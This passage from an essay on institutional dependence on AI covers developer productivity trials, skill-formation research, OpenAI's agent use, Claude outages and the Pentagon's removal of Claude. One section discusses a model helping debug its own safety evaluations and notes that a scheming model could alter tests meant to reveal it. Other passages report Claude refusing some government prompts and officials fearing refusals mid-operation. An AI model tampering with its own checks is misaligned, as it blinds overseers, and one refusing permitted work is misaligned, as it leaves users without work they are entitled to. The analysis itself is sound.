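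Nobody has shown that readers would lose their skill at 2,800 readings a year. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* tested 22 accredited British readers whose workloads ranged from 2,300 to 15,000 examinations a year, so some already had workloads near that level. The closest evidence of harm is an experiment, cited by Budzyń and colleagues, in which readers detected significantly less on mammograms when they expected AI support. As with the Polish result, the cause could be a lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill.

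The time saved on reading alone also looks unlikely to lead to large staff cuts. Hovda, Holen and Hofvind (2026) calculated in *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* that replacing one of the two readers with AI throughout Norway's screening programme would save about 3.3 person-years, or 4.5 per cent of the work of radiologists at the breast centres. The saving is small because reading a mammogram takes a minute or less, and all the reading in the country adds up to only 6.5 person-years. Radiologists would still have to discuss doubtful cases, examine the women they call back and see patients with symptoms. If AI led them to call back 5.5 per cent of women instead of 3.2 per cent, the extra work would take more time than AI saved.

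The more plausible risk is that hospitals use AI to cope with posts they can't fill. The UK is short of 2,300 clinical radiologists, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *More work than relief*, and 75 per cent of its radiology departments already use AI to identify features in scans. A short-staffed hospital could reasonably welcome the help and stop trying to recruit. Which reader AI replaces could matter too. In the Danish programme studied in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, the second readers were more experienced and more accurate than the first. A programme like this would have good reason to replace the first reader with AI, but newer radiologists might then lose a place to practise.

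No study has yet followed a screening programme long enough to find out whether its supply of trained readers shrinks in this way. If it does, the cause may be a series of ordinary budget decisions to leave posts vacant, each sensible while the software is working. The people making them would be considering that year's workload, and might never discuss who would read the mammograms without AI.

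## Programmers and AI laboratories that have built their work around AI

Researchers have come closer to a removal test with programmers than with radiologists, by paying programmers to do part of their work without AI. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has run two such trials. Programmers were noticeably less willing to take part in the second than in the first.

### What 16 developers expected, and what happened

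METR ran its first trial between February and June 2025, as Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) describe in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. The 16 participants were experienced contributors to large open-source projects and had worked on their project for an average of five years. They listed real bugs and features that needed work, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each of the 246 tasks. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, with Anthropic's Claude models.

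AI increased the time the developers took to complete a task by 19 per cent. They had expected it to cut the time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20 per cent.

Screen recordings suggest where the time went. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing instructions, waiting for the AI, checking its output and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44 per cent of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising, because these developers knew their code unusually well and the projects averaged more than a million lines of code. AI might have saved time on a small new project, or on code the developer had never seen.

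One participant, Domenic Denicola, has maintained a project called jsdom since 2012 and did 19 tasks for the trial. The agents kept ignoring the project's conventions, got stuck on simple jobs such as sorting file names, and needed constant checking. Denicola still found that getting an agent to write repetitive tests was like a game, and more engaging than writing them by hand, but didn't think it was faster. If other developers felt the same way, they could have taken up AI and kept using it without saving any time, since most people never measure how long a task would have taken without it.

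### The second trial

METR began again in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and collected data on more than 800 tasks. By then many programmers were using more capable agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can work through a task with little supervision. METR (2026) published these estimates alongside the earlier one:

| Developers | Change in time per task when AI was allowed | Confidence interval |
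|---|---|---|
| 16 in early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The later figures suggest that AI had begun to save time, but both intervals include zero. METR considers the data only very weak evidence of the size of the saving, and thinks the true saving is probably larger. More developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and they were probably the ones who gained most from it. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 per cent told METR they were holding back some tasks for the same reason. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI.

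The agents also made it harder to measure the time spent on each task, because a developer might start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting.

### What a reluctant control group shows

A trial like this needs a control group, which here meant people willing to give up AI on about half their tasks. Trouble recruiting them makes speed harder to measure, but it is also evidence of reliance. METR was offering to pay people for work they had chosen on their own projects, and some were still unwilling to do it without AI. The speed estimates can't capture this reluctance, because they come only from the people and tasks that remained in the trial.

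METR repeated its study with 57 developers, but some headlines exaggerated the problem. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) reported that METR could not repeat the study because developers refused to participate. METR says the selection effect seems to apply to a minority of developers and tasks, though that minority may include the heaviest users of AI.

Pay had also fallen, from $150 an hour to $50. METR believes developers were reluctant mainly because they expected more of AI, but accepts that the lower rate probably contributed. The trial can't separate the two effects.

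Someone who prefers a tool may still be able to work without it. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would otherwise take 20. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. Both were describing work that would be slow and unpleasant without AI, but that they could still do.

Whether a developer can manage at the slower pace without AI depends on how much work they have to finish. Suppose an employer comes to expect as much work as a programmer can do with AI. If AI cuts the time per task by 18 per cent, the programmer without it would finish 82 per cent of the work in the same hours, a fallback ratio of 0.82. For the task that takes 2 hours with AI and 20 without, the ratio is 0.1. Much as the population of a farming valley grew to fit the cereal harvest, the workload has grown to match what the programmer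 can do with AI, and this makes them dependent on it even if they have lost no skill.

It isn't clear how far companies' workloads have grown in this way. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares changes at earlier and later adopters of AI coding tools in a sample of 718 firms. Both simple assistants and agents increased the amount of coding people did, but output of finished software didn't rise to match. With agents, the bottleneck was code review, in which a colleague checks a change before it is added to the codebase. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. These firms may therefore depend on AI less than the volume of code suggests, and may have a greater need for people who can judge code.

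### Learning a new library with and without AI

People learn to judge code partly by writing it and getting it wrong. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether AI interferes with this learning. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library (a collection of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, and half could ask an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Then everyone took a quiz without AI.

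The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the others 67 per cent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference was 4.15 points out of 27, or about 0.74 standard deviations. If AI had no effect, a gap that large would arise by chance in only about one in a hundred such experiments. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned.

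AI didn't save much time in exchange. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Everyone in that group did complete both tasks, though, while four of the 26 people without AI did not. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants into six patterns:

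| How participants used AI | Number of people | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% |

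Participants who asked the AI only about concepts scored almost as well as the group without AI. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so better learners may have been more likely to ask about concepts. Those who had AI write everything finished fastest, at 19.5 minutes, which gives a junior programmer with a deadline a reason to do the same.

The experiment is better evidence about learning than the Polish colonoscopy study is about experienced doctors losing a skill, because Shen and Tamkin assigned people at random. But it covered only an hour with one library, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so it can't show whether the gap would last. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had at least seven years of coding experience. The assistant was a chatbot, and Shen and Tamkin expect people would learn even less from an agent,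 which doesn't require them to think of questions.

The researchers also had trouble keeping a control group away from AI. In their first pilot study, 35 per cent of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about 25 per cent did, despite a stricter warning. The researchers then moved to another recruitment platform where they could record screens. People doing paid tasks online have good reason to finish quickly, so their use of AI is a sign of habit and convenience more than of an inability to work without it.

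A company could easily miss a loss of learning like this one. If it counted finished tasks, it would have seen little wrong with Shen and Tamkin's AI group, whose members all finished. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that existing data on AI adoption mostly track how people use skills they already have, and show much less about whether the next generation is acquiring them. The paper doesn't claim that AI has been shown to erode learning at scale.

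### How OpenAI's researchers work with agents

The companies that build AI are also among its heaviest users. One measure of their use is the share of code that AI writes. METR reported in February 2026 that Claude Code accounted for about 4 per cent of commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. That figure covers one tool and programmers of every kind, so it is a poor guide to the laboratories. Any such share is also weak evidence of dependence, because it doesn't show whether the people who accepted the code could have written it themselves.

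At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and one in ten was using more than $7,000 worth, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November.

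Spending measures how much people use agents, not how much they need them. Amazon closed an internal leaderboard of AI use after employees ran agents excessively to climb it, according to The Next Web. OpenAI's researchers pay far less from their own budgets to start another agent than a customer would, so they may use agents for work they otherwise wouldn't have bothered to do.

According to estimates in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October agents finished 46 per cent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The estimated success rate was 79 per cent for monitoring training runs but 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. People therefore still had to rescue or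 redo much of the work. In the six months before the September report, over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

By mid-August OpenAI's agents were running for a total of 3.1 working days for every day of human work. If an hour of agent time were worth an hour of a researcher's, people alone could do 1/4.1 of the total, a fallback ratio of about 0.24. The true ratio is probably higher, since agents often fail and researchers run several at once. The ratio also depends on what pace of research OpenAI considers necessary. No contract sets that pace, but a laboratory racing its competitors may feel it can't slow down.

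The decline of office hours at OpenAI is a smaller change, but perhaps the clearest sign of a shrinking fallback. Several teams used to hold sessions where researchers could get help with experiments that had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents became good at this kind of troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding sessions to work on other improvements. Posts to one of the main internal channels for technical help also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that made up the difference. The experts still work there and could presumably resume the sessions next week. After a few years, though, new researchers might not know whom to ask, and the experts might be out of practice at explaining.

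OpenAI uses AI deliberately. It has said that it aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and that people still set research priorities and decide whether to pause or deploy a system. But a laboratory can choose to automate research without deciding to depend on the automation. The team that ended its office hours, for example, was making a sensible decision about its own time.

### A model that helped to test itself

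AI companies test a new model before release, partly to find out whether it is dangerous. In February 2026 Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which describes the model and its tests. In it, the company disclosed that its staff had used the model extensively to debug "its own evaluation infrastructure", analyse results and fix problems under time pressure.

A model with harmful goals could alter the tests meant to reveal them. Anthropic acknowledges this risk but doesn't think it was significant for Opus 4.6, because it considers such goals unlikely in models trained by its current methods and found no evidence of them in this one. Relying on that lack of evidence is partly circular, since some of the tests were of a kind the model may have helped to repair. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique of the system card, argues that Anthropic admitted the circularity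 without resolving it.

Even a model that isn't scheming could introduce a mistake into the testing code that makes a dangerous ability look absent, and it might well overlook the mistake when asked to check its work. Using the same model to write and check the code is like backing up a GPS clock with a time server that gets its time from GPS. Anthropic itself warns that, as models improve and schedules stay tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand".

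Anthropic also relied on a survey of 16 employees, because Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the score at which benchmarks could no longer rule out a higher level of risk from automated AI research. None of the employees thought the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher. The survey was a human fallback for the automated tests, but it was small, and its respondents worked for the company releasing the model.

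The system card doesn't show that Anthropic's engineers were unable to debug the tests themselves. They used the model because they were short of time, so they may have depended on it to meet the release date but otherwise only relied on it. A later date would have given them time to debug the tests themselves. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that too little time was allowed for testing, but he would probably have been comfortable with the release if the testing had been adequate.

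### What stopped when Claude Code went down

AI coding services fail fairly often, and each failure is a small, unplanned removal test. On 3 February 2026, Claude Code and Anthropic's other products went down for around 20 minutes. *Claude Code was down, forcing developers to take a long coffee break* (Warren, 2026) described developers staring at their screens until service returned. Their waiting is poor evidence of dependence, because when a tool is likely to return within the hour, waiting makes sense even for someone who could do the work by hand.

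Other outages affected only some users. On 11 March, routine maintenance left a database running slowly for almost three hours. Nobody could newly sign in to Claude Code during that time, but companies whose software connected directly to the models through an API were unaffected, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai (including login issues for Claude Code)* (2026). During an outage on 15 April, developers who had already logged in to Claude Code could keep working, but others could not log in, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude.ai, API, Claude Code* (2026).

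The same thing happened on 29 September. Existing conversations mostly recovered after about 36 minutes, but many people still couldn't sign in or start a new Claude Code session. Anthropic's *Elevated errors on claude.ai, Claude Code, Claude Cowork and the Claude API* (2026) advised anyone still signed in not to sign out, and warned that some messages from that hour might be lost. Direct connections to the models can also fail, as they did along with everything else for 35 minutes on 4 February, according to Anthropic's *Elevated errors on Claude models* (2026).

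These reports record which services stopped, but not how much work programmers did in the meantime. A team could have written code by hand, switched to a rival's agent or stopped working. Switching would show that the team could work without Anthropic, but not whether it could work without AI. The outages were also far shorter than a deliberate removal, such as the Pentagon's removal of Claude from its networks.

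Programmers who go back to writing code by hand still need somewhere to store and share it. In August 2026, GitHub reported that commits had doubled in four months and that the new peak in traffic had caused capacity failures and an outage (Campbell, 2026, *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*). Coding agents probably caused much of that growth, given how quickly their use has spread. If so, heavy use of AI by some programmers can interrupt the work of others who don't use it.

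## The Pentagon's removal of Claude from its networks

Outages of Claude Code last minutes or hours, but in February 2026 the US government ordered the armed forces to permanently stop using Claude and all other Anthropic products, and gave them six months to do so. This was a removal test, and it began just before a war with Iran. It removed only one company's models, though, and the Pentagon still used AI from other companies.

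### How Claude came to be alone on classified networks

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the lawsuits over the ban. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Anthropic became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work in late 2024. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) publicly known to run on classified networks.

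Staff usually reached Claude through software from other companies, such as the defence contractor Palantir, whose Maven Smart System combines intelligence from many sources and speeds up the choice of targets. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent. It was added to existing software to summarise information and had no connection to weapons.

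Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 the government authorised Claude for sensitive unclassified work. In July the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic, worth up to $200 million, to integrate AI across the department. The vetting assessed whether Claude was secure enough to use, not what the military would do without it. It may also have helped leave the Pentagon with a single model, since every rival had to pass a similar process.

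### The dispute over permitted uses

Anthropic's terms had always barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's portal for AI tools, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

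Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake might cause. He also argued that AI makes surveillance possible on a scale that existing law was not written to address. Amodei said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

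The Pentagon held that elected leaders and commanders, not a software company, should decide how the military uses a lawful tool. In Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), a senior official said that the boundaries of the two restrictions were unclear, and that it was unworkable to negotiate individual cases with Anthropic or to have Claude unexpectedly block something. Emil Michael, the under secretary in charge of the Pentagon's AI, said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company in real time to ask for an exception.

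Michael was also worried about dependence. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the forces had used Anthropic's AI in the raid. Anthropic has described this as a routine inquiry, but Michael took it as a threat. On a podcast quoted by Fortune (2026), he recalled wondering what would happen if the software went down or refused a request in the next fight. He raised this with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and described "a whoa moment" when the leadership realised how dependent it was on one provider.

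Anthropic could not have switched Claude off during an operation. The California court found it undisputed that the company cannot see, alter or shut down a model once it is running on military systems. But a model can refuse a request because of how its developer trained it, without anyone intervening. In 2025, for example, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The military had its own version with fewer restrictions and tested each new model before using it, which made such a refusal less likely but not impossible.

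### From the announcement to the removal order

On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would either designate the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. Reports date the designation differently because it happened in stages, which the California ruling and O'Brien and Toropin (2026), in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*, set out:

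| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the military and others to phase it out. Hegseth announced that Anthropic would become a supply chain risk. |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally made the designation. |
| 4 March | Anthropic received his letter. |
| 5 March | The Pentagon announced that it had given formal notice. Its chief information officer told the whole department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. |

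Hegseth made the designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and that Hegseth had used one of the laws illegally. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and make an operation fail. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reported.

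None of this litigation could have forced the Pentagon to keep Claude. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) accepts that the department may choose its own contractors, and the California court agreed.

### What staff had to replace

Among civilian agencies, the federal personnel office blocked access to Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. On 2 March, three days after the president's post ordering agencies to stop using Claude, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives".

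The military had more to undo. Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors in March for a report that Air Force Times published. One official said staff were doing some of the tasks Claude had done, such as searching large datasets, by hand in programs such as Microsoft Excel. Developers lost Claude Code, which they had used widely, and faced losing agents they had built to sift data. Palantir had used Claude Code to build many of the prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) in Maven, and would have to rebuild parts of the system around another model.

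A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple. But any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Joe Saunders, who runs a contractor called RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Staff also had to learn the new model's faults. Kahn worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while its replacement made different ones.

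Some staff were "slow-rolling" the move away from Claude because they were still using it to create workflows. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to do the same, expecting the government and Anthropic to settle before the deadline. These delays are weak evidence that the staff and the official needed Claude. They may have just preferred it, like the programmers who avoided METR's tasks when they would have had to work without AI, and people are reluctant to rebuild a system for a ban that might not last.

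The Pentagon also ordered its contractors to report how much they relied on Anthropic's products. Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it was "not dependent on any single LLM vendor". Ten start-ups backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures began replacing Claude in their defence work within days, according to Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*. Both cases suggest that changing suppliers was fairly easy for these companies, but they don't show how well the companies could work without AI.

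After the Pentagon removes Claude from its own networks, it may also receive software that Claude helped to write. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* reports that government lawyers told the California court that the designation before it would not stop a contractor from using Claude to write code for a national security system. To prevent this, the Pentagon would have to forbid it separately.

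### Keeping Claude until a replacement was ready

The removal tested dependence on Claude least in wartime operations, where a failure would have mattered most. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said on 17 March that it would take more than a month even to start moving off the Anthropic tools in use in the Iran war (Bloomberg Government, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). Three days later, a Marine Corps colonel told Janes that the Marines would not be using Claude in Maven. Other parts of the military kept using Claude in wartime, so nobody learned how those operations would have gone if it had been removed overnight.

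Officials' conduct suggests that they didn't want to find out what would happen if the military suddenly lost Claude. Trump wrote of Anthropic's technology, "We don't need it", but in the same post he gave the military six months to stop using it and threatened the company with criminal consequences if it was unhelpful in the meantime. Days earlier, Hegseth had considered forcing Anthropic to keep supplying it.

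Within hours of Trump's announcement, OpenAI signed a deal to put its models on classified networks, but switching models took months. In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 31 August it announced that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026).

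Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said the Maven work had moved "months ago" and the rest would follow by the end of September. The 180 days had run out on 1 September, so on that schedule the department would finish about a month late. That is still far quicker than Saunders's estimate. The Pentagon may have sped up its approvals, or Saunders may have been estimating the time needed to replace whole systems, whereas much of this work involved changing the model inside an existing system.

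Michael also said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. In March an IT contractor had told Reuters that Claude was the best model and that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. The rivals may have improved in those six months, but Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in calling the move a success. His 90 per cent figure measures how much work had moved, not whether staff were doing it as well as before.

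One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, where staff couldn't build agents or connect the AI to their email. Those limits would slow down any model, so the difference can't simply be attributed to the loss of Claude.

### Depending on a supplier and depending on a technology

An institution depends on a supplier if it can't keep up its work without that company's product, even when it is free to use a rival's. It depends on a technology if it can't keep up the work without any product of that kind. An institution can depend heavily on a technology but very little on its supplier. Southtown, the imaginary council whose clerks could sort only 300 of its 1,000 daily letters by hand, has a fallback ratio of 0.3 if it loses AI altogether. If a rival's system could sort 950 letters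 a day, Southtown's ratio would be 0.95 if it lost only its present supplier.

The ratio for losing a supplier also changes over time. On the first day Southtown has no rival system installed, so losing its supplier is as bad as losing AI, and the clerks are back to 300 letters. Once a rival system is running, the ratio rises to 0.95.

In March, no model other than Claude was publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks, so the Pentagon had nothing to switch to there, and some staff went back to Excel. This is the episode's best evidence of how the military works without this kind of AI. It shows that staff could still do some tasks manually, but not how many or how much slower the work was. They relied on this fallback only until the new models arrived.

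Most of what staff complained about was the ordinary work of switching software. An organisation that changes its payroll software also has to rebuild its procedures, get approvals and retrain people, but that doesn't mean it can't pay its staff without one particular company. The Pentagon's case was more serious because it had no approved alternative during a war. It probably did depend on Claude for some of its work in that period, but it is impossible to say how much because it decided to keep using Claude until replacements were ready. If Michael's account is right, this dependence had almost gone by September.

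Dependence on AI was never tested, and it may well have grown while Claude was being removed. Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official cited in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). More users alone don't mean more dependence, but Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" of the systems the military used to analyse data, Stanley says in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). If the military has retired those systems, it has fewer to fall back on.

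The pace of work may have risen too. Stanley said that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, or about 340 a day. If commanders come to expect that pace, staff could come to depend on Maven without losing any skill, just as programmers can come to depend on AI when their workload grows. Striking more targets may not make a campaign more successful.

Using several models protects the Pentagon if it quarrels with one developer or if one falls behind. It offers less protection against problems that affect all the models. They all need secure computing power, for example, which the official who gave Maven's user numbers called one of the department's biggest challenges. Maven itself also comes from a single supplier, Palantir, so a commander using it depends on that company whether they choose ChatGPT or Grok.

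The appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. In an order quoted by MeriTalk, it said that judges should be slow to manage "how, and through whom" the military obtained "vital AI technology" in wartime. The parties disputed who should supply the AI, and nobody in the case asked whether the military should be able to fight without it.

### What the July 2025 agreement decided

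People with authority deliberately made the $200 million agreement, under which the Pentagon would pay Anthropic to help integrate AI for a set period and up to a set price. Defence agencies had already been using Claude for months, and the agreement didn't prevent them from approving a second model. The agreement counts as a decision to depend on Claude only if someone considered what losing Claude would mean, perhaps by asking for an exit plan.

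Michael's account suggests that nobody decided to depend on Claude. He took over the Pentagon's AI work in August 2025, a month after the $200 million agreement, and only then read the contracts in detail. In September 2026 he said that relying on only one model had been a mistake, whatever the merits of the dispute with Anthropic. He has an interest in blaming other people, and told Pirate Wires (2026) that the Biden administration officials who signed the first deals had been asleep. But the $200 million agreement was signed in Trump's second term, and Michael himself became alarmed only in January 2026, about five months after he took charge, when a question from Anthropic about the raid in Venezuela made him think about losing Claude.

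The Pentagon has since made a clear decision to have several suppliers, and it has also made a larger commitment to Maven. In March 2026, as staff began removing Claude, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a formal programme of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. That order comes closer to a decision to depend on AI than the agreement with Anthropic did, but it is one only if Feinberg considered how commanders would manage without Maven.

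## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The Pentagon could replace Claude within months because rival models existed and someone with authority had ordered the change. Most of the other cases lacked at least one of those conditions.

| Case | What attracted users | What they lost | Who could have decided | How the dependence came to light | Did anyone reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
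| House mice in the Levant | Food and shelter | Probably some ability to live away from people | Nobody | Wild mice regained ground when people moved more often | Not once permanent farming villages existed |
| Early cereal farmers | More food from the same land | Enough wild food for everyone | Each household, but only for its own fields | Britain's population probably fell as cereals declined | Partly, in Britain, with cattle and far fewer people |
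| Satellite time | A free, very accurate clock | Other sources of time, including Loran-C | The US government for Loran-C, each company for its own clocks | Official studies, then the 2016 error | Hardly, though alternatives are on sale |
| Pilots and doctors | Less routine work and, for some doctors, more growths found | Pilots' navigation skills; doctors' losses are uncertain | Airlines, hospitals and regulators | Simulator tests and days without AI | Norwegian doctors showed no lasting loss; nobody tested whether the pilots could recover |
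| Programmers and AI laboratories | Faster or more pleasant work | Some practice and learning | Employers and laboratory managers | Some programmers declined to work without AI, which shows reliance at least | Nobody has tried |
| The Pentagon and Claude | The only model known to run on classified networks | Nothing clear, since it had no approved alternative to begin with | The officials who approved and bought it | A question about a raid, then the removal order | Largely, for the supplier; not for AI |

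### A common sequence and its exceptions

Most of these cases follow at least part of the same sequence. Something offers a benefit that is easy to get, and its users adjust their work or lives to it. Their fallback then deteriorates, and they discover this when the benefit disappears.

An accounting firm not included in the table went through all four steps. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes how its accountants relied for years on software that automated one of their processes. When a less automated package replaced it, they could no longer carry out the process. The paper explains this as a loop: people who rely on software become complacent, so they pay less attention to what it is doing, practise less and check its output less carefully. Their skill declines, and they and their managers may not notice. In an earlier case study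 led by Rinta-Kahila, an IT service firm discontinued its software for fixed-assets accounting. There, too, the loss of skill became apparent only after the software was gone, but the staff then found ways to cope.

*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) warns that companies replacing people with AI could make the same mistake, maintaining output while losing the ability to recover from a failure. The paper presents no new data, but the accounting cases show that the mechanism is real.

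The six cases in the table depart from the sequence in different ways, most of all in how the fallback decays. A fallback ratio can drop because people can do less without the technology or because they have more to do. Population growth made cereal farmers dependent, and growing workloads could do the same to programmers and military staff even if they forget nothing.

Many phone networks never had a fallback because their equipment depended on GPS from the start. The 2016 error also didn't reveal that dependence, since government studies had identified it years earlier. Leopard cats in China adjusted to farming villages for millennia without becoming dependent on them. It is still unclear whether experienced doctors had any lasting loss of skill.

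These cases can't show how often institutions drift into dependence. An institution that saw the danger early and kept a good fallback would have had an uneventful outage, and few researchers would have written about it.

### An invented office that saves money every year

Suppose an office must decide 100 applications a day and has 20 staff, who can each decide five a day without help. It then buys an AI system that drafts the decisions. The work goes faster, so the office doesn't replace people who leave. Those who remain get less practice at deciding applications from scratch.

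| | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 20 | 17 | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Cases each person could decide unaided per day | 5 | 4.8 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4 |
| Cases the office could decide unaided per day | 100 | 81.6 | 63 | 46.2 | 32 |
| Fallback ratio | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.32 |

Each year for four years, the manager asks the finance committee to leave three posts empty. The committee asks whether the office can handle next year's cases with three fewer people. With the AI running it can, so the committee approves the saving. The number of cases the office could decide without the AI has fallen by two-thirds, but nobody learns this because nobody asks.

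Most of the fall comes from the empty posts. The ratio in year 4 would have been 0.40 if the staff had kept all their skill, and 0.80 if the office had kept all 20 people and only their skill had declined. A manager who tested the remaining staff would find them somewhat slower than before, and could easily miss the larger problem of the empty posts.

If the office can recruit and train four people a year, going back would take at least three years, because it has 12 people to replace. Its 20 staff, deciding four cases each, would then handle only 80 a day. To reach 100, they would have to regain their old speed, or the office would have to hire five more people. If someone had asked about the ratio after the first year, when only three posts were empty, the office could have refilled them within a year.

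### A threshold for losing skill

The fall in skill in the invented office is stipulated. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) try to derive such a fall from three assumptions: people need some existing skill in order to learn more, they learn only by doing the work, and they forget what they don't practise. The title comes from ecology, where a richer food supply for prey can destabilise the populations of both predator and prey, much as better AI destabilises human skill in their model.

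The model has two equations:

change in *H* = *α*(*H* + *ε*)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − *βHD*

change in *D* = *D*(1 − *D*)[*γ*(*K* − *H*) + *δD*]

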